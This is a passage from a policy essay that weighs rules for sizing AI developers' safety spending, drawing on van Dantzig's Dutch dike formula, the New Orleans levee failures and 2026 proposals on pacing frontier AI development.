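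The second rule is best for harms common enough to measure, but nobody has the data to apply it to the gravest harms. A limit or a condition is safer for those harms, provided that someone other than the developer judges compliance.

### One company under four rules

Suppose a company's model has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster (these figures are invented). The company can buy four safeguards, each of which reduces the risk left by the earlier ones.

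| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Chance of disaster afterwards | Expected harm prevented a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 million | 0.5% | $500 million |
| B | $100 million | 0.2% | $300 million |
| C | $200 million | 0.1% | $100 million |
| D | $400 million | 0.05% | $50 million |

Now suppose that the starting chance is really 10%, and that each safeguard lowers it in the same proportion as before.

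| Rule | Starting chance 1% | Starting chance 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed share, worth $300 million | A and B, with $150 million left for something else | The same |
| Until the next dollar stops paying | A and B, for $150 million | All four, for $750 million |
| Limit of 0.1% a year | A, B and C, for $350 million | All four still leave 0.5%, so the company has to stop |
| Release only once A, B and C work | A, B and C, for $350 million, plus any delay | The same |

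Only the second and third rules tie spending to how dangerous the model is, and they work only if somebody can estimate that danger.

### Fixed shares

OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute was a rule of this kind. In 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors went further, calling for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use (cited in Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). A published share is easy to understand, and it protects safety staff in a bad quarter because outsiders can notice a cut.

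A safety budget set as a share measures spending rather than results. In Gan's model, nearly tripling safety's share of compute, from 5% to 14.8%, speeds up safety learning by only about 36%. That figure follows from an assumption of steeply diminishing returns, but a company that ran out of good safety projects would also gain little from spending more.

A company can also relabel other work as safety. To discourage this, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the law require at least 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for "transparent" safety work, whose code and results the company must publish, with limited exceptions. An auditor would not have to decide what counts as safety, because few companies would publish work that helps their rivals build better models. A company could still run useless experiments and publish them, so a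 required share of compute for safety works better as a minimum than as a target.

### Van Dantzig's dike formula

In February 1953 a storm broke the Dutch dikes in 67 places and killed more than 1,800 people. Engineers had traditionally built the dikes to withstand the highest flood on record, but mathematicians advising the government's Delta Commission asked what height would be worth paying for. One of them, van Dantzig, treated the problem as one of insurance in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956). The country pays for higher dikes now and sets aside a fund to cover all future flood losses, and the best height minimizes the total.

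Let p be the current yearly chance of a flood, L the loss if one happens, X the number of metres added, k the cost of each added metre, and r the discount rate.

1. Raising the dike costs a fixed sum to start the work, I, plus kX.
2. High tides become rarer with height at a steady rate, a, so the chance of a flood falls to p × e^(−aX).
3. The expected annual loss is then pL × e^(−aX). A fund that earns interest at rate r and pays this out forever must hold pL × e^(−aX) ÷ r.
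4. The total cost is I + kX + (pL ÷ r) × e^(−aX).
5. The total is smallest where one more bit of height costs exactly as much as it saves, which is where k = (apL ÷ r) × e^(−aX).
6. Solving for X gives the best added height:

X = (1 ÷ a) × ln(apL ÷ (rk))

If apL is no larger than rk, even the first centimetre costs more than it saves, and the dike should stay as it is.

Van Dantzig's most cautious inputs were a flood chance of 0.38% a year, a loss of 10 billion guilders, a cost of 42 million guilders per metre of added height, a discount rate of 2% after allowing for growing wealth, and a decay rate of 2.6 per metre for the flood chance as the dike rises. With these inputs, the formula gives a rise of about 1.8 metres, which would leave a yearly flood chance of about 1 in 31,000. A longer version allows for sinking land and later repairs, and doubles the loss to cover human lives and other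 things without a price. With the same inputs, it gives a rise of about 2.5 metres, to a height of 6.73 metres. Van Dantzig thought it too pessimistic to assume the worst about every input at once and suggested a height of roughly 6 metres.

The flood chance that remains at the best height is rk ÷ (aL). This does not depend on the starting chance p, so the new dike should be equally safe however bad the old one was. Land worth ten times as much should have a tenth of the flood chance, which leaves the expected annual loss at rk ÷ a regardless of L.

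*From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*, by the economist Eijgenraam, corrects van Dantzig's plan, which returned a dike to the same flood chance after every upgrade. In a growing economy, the expected loss should stay within a constant range, so the flood chance has to keep falling. A developer whose model gains users every month is in a similar position.

### The inputs that AI lacks

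Because the dike formula uses the logarithm of the flood probability, a tenfold error in that probability changes the best height by less than 0.9 metres. That change costs about 37 million guilders, which is small compared with a 10 billion guilder loss.

An AI developer could try a similar calculation. Suppose each $100 million a year spent on safeguards halves the chance of a $1 trillion disaster. Because the company buys this protection again each year, the calculation doesn't need a discount rate.

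| Yearly chance without safeguards | Best yearly spending |
|---|---|
| 10% | $944 million |
| 1% | $612 million |
| 0.1% | $279 million |
| 0.01% | Nothing |

A thousandfold difference in the estimated risk changes the recommended budget from nothing to almost $1 billion a year. But spending too little is potentially a far more expensive mistake than spending too much. Spending $944 million a year when the true chance is 0.01% wastes about $840 million of it, while spending nothing when the true chance is 10% means an expected loss of $100 billion a year. Van Dantzig chose cautious inputs for the same reason.

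This argument for caution depends on the invented claim that $100 million halves the risk. Of the formula's main inputs, AI developers know only one at all well:

- **The chance of disaster, p.** The Dutch had fifty years of high-tide records, from 1888 to 1937, that followed a simple curve. Even there, the highest floods tended to be worse than the curve predicted. Nobody has a comparable record of AI disasters.
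- **The effect of each extra safeguard, a.** The sea does not look for a way around a new dike. People who want to misuse a model do, and one trick may defeat several layers of protection.
- **The loss, L.** The formula assumes that the country repairs its dikes within a year and carries on. Van Dantzig knew this could fail, and sketched a curve in which the loss jumps once too little of the country is left to pay for recovering the rest. No insurance fund can cover human extinction.
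- **The cost, k.** Developers know this for some safeguards, such as Anthropic's filters, which now add about 1% to the compute a model uses. They don't know what it would cost to make a very capable model reliably safe, or whether they could.

Engineers using the formula also need to know the water level at which a dike gives way. TU Delft's *Optimization Example* notes that the method considers only water running over the top, but the canal walls in New Orleans broke before water ran over them.

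Van Dantzig thought "the responsible authorities", not mathematicians, should decide how to value the lives at risk. Doubling the loss to allow for deaths implied roughly 1 million guilders for each person killed in 1953. He wrote 100,000, apparently through an arithmetic slip, and considered even that too high for a general norm. He thought any acceptable figure would raise the dike by barely a centimetre. A company that profits from the release is a poor substitute for a responsible authority. The marginal rule therefore suits an AI developer best for choices where mistakes are frequent, countable and survivable, such as how many fraud attempts a filter should catch.

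### Limits set in law: the Dutch system

The Netherlands did not turn its calculations into legal limits until 1996. The law divided the country into areas ringed by dikes and gave each a standard, expressed as a yearly chance, that ranged from 1 in 1,250 along the upper rivers to 1 in 10,000 in the crowded west. The government's own economic planning bureau later published *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* (Eijgenraam and Morks, 2006), which argued that these standards rested on an incomplete and incorrect way of weighing damage against cost.

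In 2017 the Dutch introduced new standards that apply to individual stretches of dike and cover every way a dike can fail. By 2050, nobody behind the main dikes should face more than a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of dying in a flood. Stretches that protect many people or much property have to meet a stricter standard, based partly on costs and benefits. The Dutch therefore combine the second and third rules, with a minimum level of protection for each person and more where the benefits justify the cost.

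A duty to check dikes and a program to pay for upgrades also support the limits. Whoever manages a main dike, usually a regional water authority, must check it against its standard at least every twelve years. If the dike falls short, a program funded half by the national government and half by the water authorities normally pays 90% of the upgrade. The national share comes from the Delta Fund, which spends more than €1 billion a year on flood protection and water supply. A water authority that reports a weak dike therefore knows where most of the repair money will come from. The Corps's New Orleans office had no duty to check and no fund to draw on.

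The Dutch system is expensive, and the shortfalls its regular checks find can take decades to fix. In 2011 a national check found that about a third of the main defenses did not meet the standards of the time. The country expects to strengthen roughly 1,500 kilometres of dike by 2050, nearly a century after the flood. Standards are also hard to change once years of construction depend on them, and den Heijer, van Gelder and Kok were still studying how to do it in practice in *Risk-Aware Updating of Reliability Standards for Flood Defences* (2025).

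Lifland and colleagues suggest a similar limit for AI, such as less than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe a month, as estimated by outside assessors. A 1% monthly risk is about 11% a year, roughly 11,000 times the yearly chance of dying in a flood that the Dutch accept. A limit that high shows how dangerous they think the present course is.

The main objection is that nobody can measure such a risk well enough to enforce the limit. Buck Shlegeris, who wrote the Redwood Research essay on safety budgets, expects that if regulators ever set a limit, companies' risk assessments will be wrong, so the limit will hardly matter. A limit also gives companies that meet it no reason to buy further safeguards, even cheap ones.

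### Releasing only when named safeguards work

The fourth rule sets a condition instead of a spending figure. The strictest version requires a company to make a safety case, an argument that a model will not cause serious harm or escape control, and to stop if outside auditors are not convinced. The company does not have to estimate every dollar of loss, and delay automatically becomes part of the safety budget.

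*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) makes two serious objections to requiring a safety case before deployment. The first is that a condition on deployment does nothing about other dangers, such as theft of the research behind an unreleased model, and may lead the company to slow down too late, because it plans to stop only when it reaches the danger. The second is that nobody knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgments while under heavy pressure to say yes, and companies could continue as before with official approval.

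These objections count most against a general promise that a model is safe, and less against narrower conditions that a company can clearly fail. For example, a condition could require that the model's weights be on a secured system, or that an outside team attack the filters for a fixed number of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. An auditor can check these conditions now, although they leave some risks uncovered.

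The wording of the condition matters too. A draft bill from Anthropic that leaked in October would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Those figures set the size of the harm, but regulators would still have to decide how likely the harm must be before they could block a model. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to the bill's scope, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The draft covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and Sacks thought it would eventually cover many start-ups.

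### Who should give up the compute?

Extra compute for safety has to be taken from another use. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares two sources. Taking it from customers reduces the service they get now, while taking it from capabilities research delays better models.

Gan's model covers one company for 18 months, from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, the company gives 50% of its compute to capabilities research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. Safety research produces knowledge that lowers every later risk. A regulator tries to minimize the chance of catastrophe, but customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of their service over the period, and no milestone may slip by more than a year, in case a rival catches up.

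| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Chance with more safety compute, taken from customers and spent early |
|---|---|
| 75% | 51% |
| 25% | 14% |

In both cases the total hazard roughly halves. Spending early helps because knowledge gained in the first months lowers the risk in every later month. Cutting capabilities research as well, within the same limit on lost service, lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point.

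A developer loses less by taking compute for safety from its customers if they could use the research machines as soon as the research is finished, because delaying the research would then keep a large amount of computing power from them. Taking it from capabilities research is better if customers would end up with less than about 63.5% of the compute. The better choice also depends on how much compute the company uses for research at the start. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending goes to things other than paying customers, and concludes that such a company should take the compute from research. That 73% includes safety work and other internal uses, which makes the conclusion less certain.

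Gan acknowledges that these are results of a scenario, not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group, as does the judgment that stricter regulation would lower it to 40%. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to set how well safety research works in the model. Because Gan assumes that safety research works, the model's results are not evidence that it does. Gan also assumes that safety knowledge never goes out of date as AI models improve, that the danger ends after the 18 months, and that the regulator can see and control every use of compute.

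Even the better outcome in the table, a 14% chance of catastrophe, would fail any limit that a flood authority would recognize.

### Capping capabilities research

Dean and Larsen would limit the dangerous work directly instead of setting a safety budget. They propose letting each company use at most 15% of its compute for capabilities research. Their rough estimate is that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay rapid AI self-improvement by about a year. They think this delay is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

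A cap on capabilities research frees compute but doesn't ensure that it goes to safety. In the paper's illustration, a looser cap of 20% cuts capabilities research from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. Of the 46 percentage points freed, 32 go to customers, 7 to filters against misuse and 7 to other research, including safety.

One difficulty is defining capabilities research, and Dean and Larsen admit they have no crisp definition. Competition with China is a bigger difficulty. Westover, who wants to slow down, estimates the American lead at several months, so a one-year delay by American companies alone could erase that lead. Westover adds that Chinese developers would also slow down somewhat, because they build partly on American progress.

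### Amodei's plan and its critics

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed this in November with an outline for federal law:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block training, internal use or release.
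3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. After finishing a much more capable model, a company waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models.
5. Government and industry govern the overall pace of AI development.

Under the plan, companies would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and states could pass stricter laws in most areas. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian countries might build powerful AI first.

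Anthropic has also acted alone. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. It will also try a 14-day version of the waiting period. If the release slips by six weeks and each week costs up to $500 million, as estimated earlier, the delay could cost about $3 billion.

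Most of the published criticism from safety advocates is that the waiting period is too short. Lifland, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), estimates the median delay that each measure would cause:

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait, for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
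| 14 days' wait, for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Using the AI Futures Project's model, Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, but thinks the model slightly understates the effect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get similar results, which they explain by noting that researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. They also use the AI Futures Project's model, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Gould and Bostock also point out that Amodei had hoped to gain an extra year or two.

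These figures show only how long the measures delay progress. Anthropic says it used its six weeks to protect the weights and improve alignment, and a short delay that achieved both could be worth more than a long one without either benefit.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei about liability and state law but considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to the September essay by asking whether an industry should regulate itself when the company proposing the rules is winning the race. The November plan partly addresses this by giving the government power to block a model. Shortly before the plan appeared, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody had said what pacing would mean in practice, and the plan's waiting period is at least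 a specific proposal.

A fixed testing period could also be fairly easy to check. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the exact weights, then use that version only for safety tests until a set number of days has passed. The period might start at 10 days and rise to 90. It will sometimes be longer or shorter than the tests need, but a company cannot end it early by declaring that the tests went well.

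### When a budget buys appearances

Every rule so far assumes that money and time set aside for safety go to whatever reduces risk most. Shlegeris describes two situations in which they do. In the first, the developer shares safety advocates' concerns but has to hurry because of a competitor. In the second, the developer cares less, but valued employees can threaten to quit, and management lets them choose safety measures within a fixed budget of money and time. These employees will pick the measures that reduce risk most within that budget, and they can see whether the company carries them out.

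A company is less likely to spend safety money well when it is mainly trying to satisfy regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. Regulators need measures they can describe in advance and verify from outside, which may not be the most useful ones. Shlegeris therefore recommends asking for specific measures instead of a larger budget, and favoring techniques that still work when the company using them is not very sincere.

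This is a strong argument against judging companies by their safety spending. It is a weaker argument against regulation, because the first situation depends on well-meaning managers and the second on employees who are willing to leave.

### Five practices from the flood record

Developers can adopt several practices under any of the four rules.

An AI developer could reserve staff and compute for a fresh risk assessment before it starts training a model, and make the assessment due after a set time or a set gain in ability, whichever comes first. The New Orleans District spent nine years improving a storm-surge model partly because it had no routine or fund for checking the levees. Regular reviews can become a formality, as at Oroville, where reviewers sometimes copied text from the previous report. The money should therefore pay for people who did not write the last assessment to go back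 to the original test results.

**Developers should report the remaining risk to the people exposed to it.** The Army Corps of Engineers told Congress every year that the finished levees would withstand the design storm. An AI developer should report what its safeguards miss as well as what they stop. Publishing weaknesses can help attackers, so the developer should give the details only to regulators and evaluators. But it should still give the overall failure rate to customers and to the hospitals and power companies that would have to deal with an attack. Some of the worst risks have no credible single estimate, and for those the developer should report a range and explain the reasons for it.

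**The cost of later changes.** Raising the planned New Orleans walls was cheap in 1966 but very expensive once builders had finished whole sections. Before releasing a model, a developer could work out what it would cost to add a filter, restrict access or withdraw the model once businesses depend on it. Software is much easier to change than a levee, and safeguards can become cheaper, as Anthropic's filters did, so waiting is sometimes sensible. But a company that publishes a model's weights can never recall them, so it has to pay for any protection beforehand.

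An AI developer should assess the combined risk of its safety decisions. In New Orleans, one group of studies supported building long canal walls and another led to shallower foundations for them, but nobody calculated the combined risk. A developer may widen access, shorten outside testing and loosen a filter within a few months, each for a good reason. The joint effect is difficult to estimate, and a precise-looking total could give false confidence. As a simpler check, the developer can have testers attack the complete system as customers will receive it, while one named person keeps a list of everything changed since the last full assessment.

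**Someone should have the authority to stop work.** Neither the Corps's reviewers nor its local partners had the job of halting work on a system that no longer met its standard. At an AI company, one person or committee should have to approve each major training run and release, and work should stop without that approval. The best argument against this is that a company that stops alone may lose customers to a less careful one. The chief executive can also replace whoever refuses to approve. Both problems are smaller if the law requires this approval at every frontier developer and a company needs a regulator's consent to dismiss whoever withheld it.
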